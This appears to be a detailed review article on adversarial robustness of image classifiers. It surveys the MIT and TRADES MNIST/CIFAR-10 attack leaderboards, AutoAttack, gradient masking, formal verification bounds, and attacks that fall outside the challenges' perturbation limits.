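Different attacks also broke nearly the same digits. When Gowal and colleagues combined their three strongest attacks digit by digit, accuracy fell from 88.21% to 88.18%, a difference of three digits. Combining all the entries on the board would probably lower accuracy below 88.00%, but this overlap suggests not by much.

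### The CIFAR-10 record

The 2018 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from Mądry and colleagues ends with two entries by Zheng from August of that year. The later figures in this table come from the attackers' papers, and the final leaderboard may list a lower figure.

| Accuracy | Attack | Date | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.92% | FGSM, CW loss | December 2017 | |
| 47.04% | PGD, 20 steps | December 2017 | 788 |
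| 45.21% | PGD, 20 steps, 10 random restarts | August 2018 | 183 |
| 44.71% | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 50 |
| 44.51% | FAB | 2019 | 20 |
| 44.03% | MultiTargeted | 2019 | 48 |
| 44.00% | PGD with output-diversified initialization | 2020 | 3 |

The pattern is much the same as on MNIST. Ten restarts reduced the number of photographs the network classified correctly by 183, and all later methods together reduced it by another 121. This time the group had not put an attack with restarts on the leaderboard, and nobody else did for eight months. Zheng submitted one three days after the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, which had briefly looked like an improvement of 233 photographs on PGD because the leaderboard only had PGD without restarts. Its improvement on PGD with restarts was 50.

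*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation limit. FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the network switch to another label, and the attacker then compares that change with the limit. At the challenge's limit of 8, a photograph counts as misclassified if the smallest change FAB finds is 7, and as correct if it is 9. One run therefore estimates robust accuracy at every limit.

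FAB's lead over PGD also depended on tuning. Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD 1,000 steps and 180 restarts, and it reached the same 44.51%. At that budget, MultiTargeted lowered the score further, to 44.05% by itself and 44.03% in the mixture with the CW loss. Even with one restart per wrong label, it beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts, as the theory predicts for a network that is nearly linear around each photograph. When they pooled the successes of all three attacks, the score stayed at 44.03%, so ordinary PGD had not broken any photograph that the mixture missed.

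Tashiro and colleagues lowered the figure by just three more photographs, but they used only 3,000 gradient steps per photograph (20 restarts of 150 steps each), compared with 180,000 for MultiTargeted.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, testers of new defenses had several strong attacks to choose from, but most needed tuning for each network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four of them into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two of the four are new versions of PGD, and the others are FAB and Square Attack. A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

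The new versions of PGD, called Auto-PGD, adjust their own step size. The first steps are 2ε long, enough to cross the entire allowed range. The attack can then halve the step size at fixed checkpoints, which fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. It does so if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best picture found so far and searches more finely around it.

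Ordinary PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few steps. Croce and Hein compared it with Auto-PGD on 1,000 test images for the MIT and TRADES networks, using seven fixed step sizes for PGD. Auto-PGD always reached a higher loss, whatever its budget.

The other change is to the loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to step in. A defender can cause this by accident. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves every decision the same but makes the network look far more confident. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defense in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

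They therefore designed a loss that such scaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

In the denominator, z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 8 and 4 and the first label is correct, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −1/3. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/600, which is still −1/3, but changes the CW loss from −2 to −200.

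AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first runs Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The second runs Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, once for each of nine wrong labels, much as MultiTargeted does. The third, FAB, also targets nine labels in turn, and the fourth, Square Attack, is limited to 5,000 queries. Each run of the first three attacks, which are gradient-based, takes 100 steps.

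RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, lists the network from Mądry and colleagues' paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack, but doesn't specify whether this is the challenge network. It plausibly is, since the score differs by no more than four images from the best results on the formerly secret network. But the group's public network was trained with the same method and might well score the same. On MNIST, the public and secret networks scored within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other under Zheng and colleagues' attack.

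### The TRADES challenge

Zhang, Yu and colleagues opened a similar challenge for TRADES, the training method in their 2019 paper *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES adds a penalty to the training loss when a small change to a picture changes the network's output. The challenge had no black-box phase. Anyone could download the trained networks, test pictures and scoring script, and score an attack themselves. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10, slightly below the MIT challenge's 8/255.

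| Attack | Date | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.48% | 84.92% |
| Repeated FGSM, 1,000 steps | initial entry | 95.60% | 56.43% |
| FAB | 7 June 2019 | 93.33% | 53.44% |
| AutoAttack | initial entry, undated | | 53.08% |
| MultiTargeted | 31 October 2019 | | 53.07% |
| PGD with output-diversified initialization | 16 February 2020 | | 53.01% |
| Square Attack | 10 March 2020 | 92.58% | |
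| EWR-PGD | 9 September 2020 | 92.52% | 52.95% |
| CAA | 14 December 2020 | | 52.94% |
| EWR-PGD, second entry | 20 December 2020 | 92.47% | 52.92% |
| ITA | 27 August 2021 | 92.46% | 53.85% |

Between the 1,000-step attack and the last record, the number of images classified correctly under attack fell by 314 for the MNIST network and 351 for the CIFAR-10 network. FAB, the first outside entry on both leaderboards, accounts for 227 of the MNIST images and 299 of the CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, Square Attack lowered the count by another 75, and the three entries after it lowered it by 12 in total. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack came within 16 images of the final record without any tuning for this network.

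Zhang and colleagues also kept much weaker attacks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. DeepFool, an older method that looks for small changes, left 61.38% accuracy in the version that measures change by L-infinity distance and 81.55% in the version that uses Euclidean distance. The second figure is barely below the accuracy on unaltered photographs, because an attack that minimises one kind of distance can easily exceed a limit on another.

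The TRADES networks ended about four and a half points above the MIT network on MNIST and nine points above it on CIFAR-10. But fewer people attacked the TRADES MNIST network, which received five outside entries compared with twelve for the MIT one.

The drops also look larger than those on the MIT boards partly because the first attacks were weaker. Repeated FGSM is essentially PGD, and the initial entry apparently ran it from a single starting point. Without using a new method, Gowal and colleagues split the same 1,000 gradient steps into 20 restarts of 50, tuned the settings, and lowered the CIFAR-10 network's score to 54.05%. That accounts for 238 of the 351 photographs in the network's total drop.

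## Why did these defenses hold when so many others broke?

The MIT defenses held in the sense that their accuracy under attack levelled off close to what the defenders had reported. By the last records, attacks made the networks misclassify 12% of the MNIST digits and 56% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The strongest attacks in Mądry and colleagues' own paper had already reduced accuracy to 89.3% and 45.8% on networks trained the same way, so years of outside work lowered each figure by less than two percentage points. Many other defenses of the time fell from a high reported accuracy to almost zero once somebody designed an attack for them.

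### Training against a strong attack

The simplest explanation is that the MIT networks were trained on PGD attacks, and most of the attacks on the leaderboards were variations on PGD. PGD started from a new random point each time a picture came up in training, so over many passes the network was trained on many different altered versions of it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on FGSM also resisted the attack it had trained on, but scored 0% against PGD. The networks trained on PGD seem not to have adapted only to PGD, because very different attacks did no better against them than long runs of PGD. On MNIST, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the score to 88.25% and took the lead on the leaderboard, but Gowal and colleagues had already reached 88.21% with a very long run of ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that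 causes a misclassification, only matched their long run of PGD, at 44.51%.

Network size also mattered. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained on images altered by PGD, they gave every digit the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised accuracy under PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%, but raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 79.4% to 87.3%.

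Training on PGD also doesn't guarantee that a PGD test comes close to the true error rate. Wang and colleagues attacked two other MNIST networks, both fully connected and trained on PGD with the same limit of 0.3. PGD fooled them on 39.2% and 34.4% of the digits, while the interval attack, given the same time, fooled them on 56.2% and 44.4%. PGD therefore understated the first network's error rate by at least 17 percentage points, a far larger gap than anyone has found on the challenge network.

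A defender could instead train on the stronger interval attack, but training would be slow. Wang and colleagues needed about 15.5 hours to train a small network to 80% robust accuracy this way, 47 times as long as with PGD.

### The loss landscape

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD nearly solves the inner maximisation problem, so other gradient attacks can find few adversarial examples against a network that resists PGD. They tested this by running PGD from many random starting points around the same image.

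In 20 runs per picture, the loss rose quickly, flattened out and ended at similar values. In a larger test with 100,000 starting points per picture, the final losses again clustered narrowly, at much lower values for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

The group also measured the distances between the end points, to check whether the runs had all ended at the same point. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the limit. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss therefore seemed to have many separate peaks of nearly equal height, and an attacker who reached any of them would do almost as well as one who found the highest.

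The experiment could detect a higher peak only if enough starting points led to it. Its 100,000 runs would almost certainly find a peak reached from one start in 10,000, but would miss one reached from one start in a million about 90% of the time. Mądry and colleagues accepted this limitation and compared their position with cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power. A peak that gradient methods almost never reach would matter little in practice.

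But the interval attack easily reached such peaks on the two digits where PGD never did. Wang and colleagues found that attacks with the CW loss clustered on those digits too, so clustering shows only where an attack ends up, which can be well below the highest loss.

Strictly, the conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients of the loss, and the interval attack also uses the slope of bounds on the network's output. Still, the conjecture did fairly well as a practical forecast, since all the outside attacks together brought the MNIST score only 1.6 points below the score under PGD with 50 restarts.

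### Thresholding on MNIST

MNIST is also easier to defend because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Mądry and colleagues looked inside the public and secret MNIST networks and found that both had learned to exploit this through adversarial training.

The first layer has 32 filters, each of which would normally combine a small patch of pixels. Both networks used only three of them, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel x at a time and outputs

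max(0, αx − β)

for some constants α and β. Anything below the threshold becomes zero. Take α = 1 and β = 0.5 as round numbers, with the challenge's limit of 0.3:

| Original pixel | Values the attacker can choose | Filter output before the attack | Filter output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 (faint smudge) | 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 (edge of a stroke) | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
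| 1 (ink) | 0.7 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The filter blocks changes to any pixel below 0.2. An attack on an undefended network adds up tiny effects from hundreds of pixels, but here the first layer removes most of them. The attacker can still weaken the ink and use the grey pixels at the edges of strokes.

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) rounded every pixel to one of two values, near black and near white, and counted how many pixels an attacker could still push from one value to the other. In the median digit, the attacker could push about 47 of the 784 pixels.

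They also tested how much protection rounding gives by itself. They put it in front of MIT's ordinary MNIST network, which had no other defense, and attacked the combination with a method designed for rounding. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 75.4%. MIT's adversarially trained network scored 92.7% without rounding, so one line of code can provide much of the protection that adversarial training does.

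Mądry and colleagues also tried building the features they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. One likely reason is that their filters block changes to the background but not to the ink, as the last row of the table shows, while rounding removes both. The later layers must then handle the altered ink, and adversarial training had changed those layers too. For example, both robust networks had become less likely to predict certain digits, perhaps because those digits are especially easy to attack.

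Rounding pixel values does not work as well on photographs. The CIFAR-10 training set contains about four million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no clearly separate clusters among them. When they rounded each colour channel to two values, the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.0% to 38.3%. Its accuracy under attack was 18.1%, even though they limited the attacker to changes of 2 instead of 8. With the limit at 8, the best rounding raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack only from 45.5% to 47.2%.

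Thresholding therefore helps explain why the MNIST score is twice the CIFAR-10 score, but not why the CIFAR-10 score stayed the same. It also means that MNIST results may not apply to other data. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that altering MNIST or CIFAR-10 can greatly change a model's robustness, even after retraining, and warns that some datasets may be too unrepresentative for comparing defenses.

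### The TRADES loss

TRADES also trains on pictures made by a PGD-like attack, but gives the attack a different goal. Zhang and colleagues start by splitting a model's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the model mislabels. The boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that an allowed change could push across a decision boundary, where the model switches to another label.

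Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase its robust error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of inputs spread evenly along a line, with the correct label alternating between two classes in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

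Write f(x) for the network's output on the original picture x, and x′ for a version altered within the limit. Plain adversarial training and TRADES then minimise, on average over the training pictures:

plain: max over x′ of L(f(x′), y)

TRADES: L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Plain adversarial training compares the model's output on the altered picture with the correct label. TRADES compares the output on the original picture with the label, and compares the output on the altered picture with the output on the original. The setting 1/λ determines how heavily TRADES penalises a difference between the two outputs.

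*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the usual measure of that difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the network gives a truck photograph 60% for "truck" and 40% for "automobile", and the attack swaps these probabilities. The plain loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. With 1/λ = 6, the TRADES loss is −ln 0.6 + 6 × 0.081 = 1.00, nearly half of which comes from the change in the output.

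Another photograph of a truck might get 40% for "truck" with or without the attack. The plain loss is again 0.92, even though the network is now wrong but stable. The TRADES loss is also 0.92, but all of it comes from the first term. Unlike plain training, TRADES separates the mistake from the instability, so the defender can choose how much weight to give each.

TRADES adds a little random noise to the original picture before the first step of its training attack. Without the noise, PGD would never move, because the two outputs are identical at the original picture, so their difference is at its minimum and has zero gradient.

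Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty on a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network:

| 1/λ | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The larger network in the TRADES challenge used a 1/λ of 6. It scored 56.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the MIT network, but was less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 84.9% compared with 87.3%.

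The same paper has a good test of whether training on a real attack matters. Zhang and colleagues implemented two older methods that penalise sensitivity to small changes without searching for the worst one. One compares the outputs before and after random noise, and the other penalises large gradients. Networks trained with these methods kept about 95% accuracy on unaltered photographs, but their accuracy under the PGD attack was 0.15% and 0%. Random noise almost never points in a harmful direction, so a network can be very stable under noise and still have adversarial examples around every picture.

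TRADES also did well against attacks chosen by other people. In the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used small photographs of 200 kinds of object, Zhang and colleagues' entry came first out of about 2,000 submissions. The five best attacks needed changes 11.4% larger on average to fool their model than to fool the runner-up.

### Gradient masking and the defenses that broke

Most of the defenses that failed had made adversarial examples harder to find without eliminating them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None of the nine came with a proof of its claimed resistance to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from the defense's design. The paper's attacks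 broke six of these completely and one partly.

They found three forms of the problem and a way around each.

**Shattered gradients** come from a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can run the real defense to get its output, but compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step.

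**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defense. One defense randomly resized and padded each image. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages over many draws.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long calculations. PixelDefend used a second network to clean up each picture, pixel by pixel, before it was classified. The gradient may become too small or too large to use as it passes back through all those steps. Athalye and colleagues again used an approximation. For other cases, they suggest rewriting the problem so that the attacker doesn't have to pass the gradient back through the long calculation.

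The gap between the defenders' figures and the results of these attacks was often enormous:

| Defense | Dataset | Defenders' figure | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
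| MIT adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues attacked the MIT defense but did no better than the MIT group's own attack. They concluded that the defense did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

Thermometer encoding is the most instructive failure because it was also combined with the MIT group's adversarial training. PGD could not handle the encoding, so it was replaced in training with an attack that could, but that attack was weak. The network learned to resist the weak attack and ended up with 30% accuracy under attack, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. A network's protection comes from the strength of the attack used in training, so a defense that weakens that attack can undo the benefit.

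The other survivor among the nine held up despite being weak. It was a variant of adversarial training, and its original evaluation used a powerful attack and found only about 16% accuracy at half the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Athalye and colleagues could not lower that figure much. The MIT method keeps more than 70% at the same limit. Both defenses were trained on adversarial examples, and the accuracy first reported for each was close to the truth.

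### Does the MNIST network mask its gradients?

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking:

- a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

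"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" notes that the MIT group had run all of its checks for gradient masking. The group's CIFAR-10 results are consistent with a network that doesn't mask gradients, since iterative PGD beat single-step FGSM and white-box attacks beat transferred ones. In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, by contrast, transferred attacks reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

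But when a paper covered two datasets, Athalye and colleagues tested only the harder one, so they never attacked the MNIST network. That network does show one mild sign of obfuscated gradients. Square Attack, a black-box attack, did better than every white-box attack then on the MNIST leaderboard, although a very long PGD run by Gowal and colleagues had done slightly better.

The thresholding filters may help explain why random restarts were so effective on MNIST. In the earlier example, the grey pixel is at 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. The filter's output and gradient are both zero there, so PGD does not change the pixel, even though raising it to 0.7 would change the output. A random start places the pixel between 0.1 and 0.7, and only a third of that range lies above the threshold, where the gradient is nonzero. A digit has dozens of such pixels, so starts that put the useful ones above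 the threshold together may be rare.

For a background pixel at 0, the zero gradient is accurate, because no allowed change to it has any effect. The MNIST network therefore probably combines real robustness with some masking, which slowed attackers more than it kept them from succeeding.

### Has anyone proved a lower bound?

No one seems to have published a proven lower bound on the robust accuracy of the MNIST challenge network at the limit of 0.3. Researchers have proved such bounds for other networks, and their proofs give some idea of the obstacles to proving one here.

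Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a solver that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists within the allowed changes. Each unit in their networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the solver can show that a unit's input keeps the same sign under every allowed change, the unit behaves linearly and is easy to handle. Otherwise the solver may have to consider both cases, and each such unit can double the number of combinations.

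Their MNIST results, converted from error to accuracy, show how far PGD was from the truth:

| Network | Training | Limit | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | on PGD pictures | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79% to 95.79% |
| Fully connected | on PGD pictures | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| Small convolutional | to make proofs easier | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
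| Larger convolutional | to make proofs easier | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.81% to 75.88% |

At the challenge's limit of 0.3, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by three to four and a half points. The challenge network's robust accuracy has fallen by about the same amount since the group's single run of PGD, although the gap may differ between networks.

The first and third networks have the same design, with 4,804 units. At a limit of 0.1, the version trained on PGD pictures averaged 546 uncertain units per digit and took 136 seconds to check. The version trained to make proofs easier averaged 121 uncertain units and took under four seconds. Wang and colleagues count 38,656 units in the challenge network. It was trained on PGD pictures, and its limit is three times as large, which leaves more units uncertain.

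Faster methods, such as the bound propagation behind the interval attack, replace the exact search with a looser calculation that may fail to prove that a safe digit is safe. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, developed a tighter calculation of this kind that fits on ordinary AI hardware. They raised the proven accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST network from 1% to 88% at a limit of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, they raised it from 6% to 40%, but at a limit of 2 instead of the challenge's 8.

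Proofs become much harder as the limit grows. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports proven accuracy on MNIST of 84% at a limit of 0.15, 66% at 0.2 and 22% at 0.25. The methods that reach these figures take one to about five hours per image.

The closest result to a proof for an MIT network applies to a modified version. Chen and colleagues rounded each pixel to black or white before passing the digit to an adversarially trained MIT network. An attacker can then flip only the pixels that are close enough to the midpoint. A digit with 20 such pixels has about a million possible versions, few enough for a computer to try them all. This method proved 96.4% of the test digits safe at a limit of 0.1, but only 4.3% at 0.3, because nearly all the other digits had too many pixels that could flip. The best attack on the network with rounding left about 97% accuracy, so its true robust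 accuracy could be almost anywhere between 4.3% and 97%.

For the challenge network itself, the proven range is even wider, from 0% to 88.00%. Very different attacks have produced similar results, which makes a figure near the top much more likely, but nobody has proven that any of the 8,800 digits the network still classifies correctly under every attack tried is unbreakable.

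## What could still fool the models outside the stated rules?

Every attack on the MIT leaderboards kept each pixel within the perturbation limit. Researchers who dropped that rule fooled the MIT networks, or networks trained the same way, by changing a few pixels completely or by rotating and shifting the picture. Robust training sometimes made these attacks easier.

The opposite failure occurs inside the rules. On MNIST, changes of up to 0.3 per pixel can make some digits look like different digits to a person, while the robust network still outputs the original label.

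### Large changes to a few pixels

The MNIST limit caps only the largest change to any one pixel, so it allows very large changes by other measures:

| Measure | Most the MNIST rules allow |
|---|---|
| Largest change to one pixel (L-infinity) | 0.3 |
| Total change, added up over all pixels (L1) | 784 × 0.3 = 235 |
| Euclidean distance (L2) | √784 × 0.3 = 8.4 |
| Number of pixels changed (L0) | 784 |

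Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, called the per-pixel rule an unrealistic constraint on the attacker. They used an attack called EAD, which looks for the picture x that minimises

c · f(x) + β · Σ|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| + Σ(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ)²

Here x⁰ is the original picture, and f(x) falls as a wrong label's score rises relative to the correct label's, until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin κ. The other two terms penalise the total change and the squared Euclidean distance. The penalty on total change favours attacks that change a few pixels by a lot and leave most unchanged.

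Sharma and Chen ran EAD on three undefended networks with the same design as the MIT network, then showed the altered digits to the MIT network. They used 1,000 test digits and accepted any wrong label as a success:

| Attack | Success rate | Average total change | Average Euclidean distance | Average largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
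| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 58 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| PGD, limit raised to 0.8 | 99.9% | 271 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

With κ = 30, EAD fooled the network on nearly every digit using about a seventh of the total change the challenge allowed. It broke the rules only by changing some pixels almost from black to white. Sharma and Chen printed sample digits to show that the changes were hard to notice, but the samples came from the κ = 10 setting, which succeeded only 40% of the time. They also did not ask people to label any digits.

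Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the published MIT weights more broadly. They ran many attacks under three kinds of limit and, for each kind, counted a digit as correct only if every attack failed. One of the attacks, the Pointwise Attack, uses no gradients. It adds black and white specks until the network makes a mistake, then restores the changed pixels one by one as long as the mistake remains.

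| Network | Unaltered digits | Largest pixel change 0.3 | Euclidean distance 1.5 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Undefended, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| MIT | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

When the attacker could change 12 pixels freely, the MIT network did worse than the undefended one. Changing four pixels was enough to fool the MIT network on half of the digits, while the undefended network required nine. Even random specks on up to 12 pixels reduced the MIT network's accuracy to 56%, compared with 91% for the undefended network.

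Schott and colleagues proposed a rival model, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), made up of ten networks, each trained to generate one digit. To classify a picture, ABS searches each network for the drawing that best matches the picture, starting from the best of 8,000 random tries. It then picks the digit whose network explains the picture best. Successful attacks on ABS often produced digits that people would also find ambiguous, whereas the changes that fooled the MIT network were visible but made little sense as handwriting.

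Without rounding, ABS kept only 8% accuracy under the challenge's limit, and an early version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unaltered photographs correctly. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that attackers cannot compute its gradients directly, which may have made it look stronger than it is. They designed an attack specifically for ABS and promised to release the weights so that others could try to break it.

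### Gradients that help only one kind of attacker

A network's measured accuracy under a new kind of limit depends heavily on the attack. The MIT network kept 88% accuracy against Schott and colleagues' Euclidean version of PGD, but 37% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels the network returns.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, worked out why. They trained a new network with the MIT design and method, then attacked it on 1,000 digits with and without gradients:

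| Limit | Accuracy under PGD or a variant | Accuracy under a gradient-free attack | Accuracy under all attacks | Undefended network, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change 0.3 | 91.1% | 98.5% | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| Total change 10 | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Euclidean distance 2 | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 8.5% |

PGD was the better attack under the limit used in training, where the gradients were useful. Under the other two limits, it made the network look fairly robust when it was hardly better than an undefended one.

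The thresholding filters in the first layer cause this. In the secret MIT network, they switch on at pixel values of about 0.3 or 0.7. Changes of up to 0.3 push almost no black or white pixels across either threshold, so PGD works on a smooth loss and does well.

A Euclidean limit of 2 lets the attacker turn four black pixels fully white, since √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. Those pixels cross the thresholds and can change the answer. But these filters have zero gradient at a black pixel, so PGD gets almost no information about which four to choose. An attack that tries changes and checks the label doesn't need the gradient.

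Tramèr and Boneh's best network trained on all three kinds of attack kept only 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose among them. Their networks trained on a single kind kept 78.5% against attacks limited in total change and 71.8% against attacks limited in Euclidean distance. The network trained on all three had again learned thresholding, which gave real protection against small changes to every pixel but hid the gradients that the other two attacks needed during training. Training against strong gradient attacks can therefore cause gradient masking instead of preventing it.

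Some of the conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple artificial task in which each input has one strong clue to its label and many weak ones. One attacker can reverse the strong clue by changing it a lot. Another can reverse the combined effect of the weak clues by changing each one slightly. If the strong clue points to label A and the weak ones to label B, the input may be an A altered by the second attacker or a B altered by the first. Any answer is right in one case and wrong in the other, so no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy against the two attackers, which is no better than guessing. The proof does not show that real pictures, which are far more complicated, have the same conflict.

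Later papers, including *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) and *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022), aim to train models against several kinds of change at once, more effectively or with less computation.

### Rotations and shifts

Shifting a digit by three pixels barely affects how it looks, but it turns many pixels from black to white or back, a change of 1.0 where the MNIST rules allow 0.3. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), from Mądry's group, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. They trained their networks the same way as the challenge networks but used different designs.

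The strongest attack tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts. A weaker one tried ten random combinations and kept the worst.

| Network | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
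| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

Ten tries at rotating and shifting each digit, with no access to the weights, fooled the PGD-trained MNIST network on about half of the digits. That network was much more vulnerable than an ordinarily trained one, and the difference came from shifts. The worst shift alone left the PGD-trained network with 34.1% accuracy and the ordinary one with 89.8%, while the worst rotation alone left them nearly equal, at 72.0% and 71.0%. On CIFAR-10, PGD training made little difference.

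Gradient-based search also worked poorly here. When Engstrom and colleagues used PGD to choose the angle and shift, the PGD-trained MNIST network kept 81.2% accuracy. PGD often gets stuck because the loss has many low local maxima across rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it also has large flat regions.

This weakness is easier to reduce through training. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, accuracy under the full search rose to 97.3% on MNIST and 69.2% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on rotations with shifts and on per-pixel changes, applying each kind separately. Its accuracy was 83.8% against an attacker who could choose either kind, but only 62.6% against one who could combine them, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change.

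### When the digit changes but the answer does not

The examples so far have changed the network's answer without changing what the picture shows. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for small changes that do the reverse, making people read a different digit while the network's answer stays the same.

Their method works without using the network. It starts with a test digit, such as a 1, and searches the training set for a similar-looking picture of another digit, such as a 7. To improve the match, it may rotate, shift, slant or resize the training picture. It then moves every pixel of the 1 towards the matching pixel of the 7, by at most 0.3.

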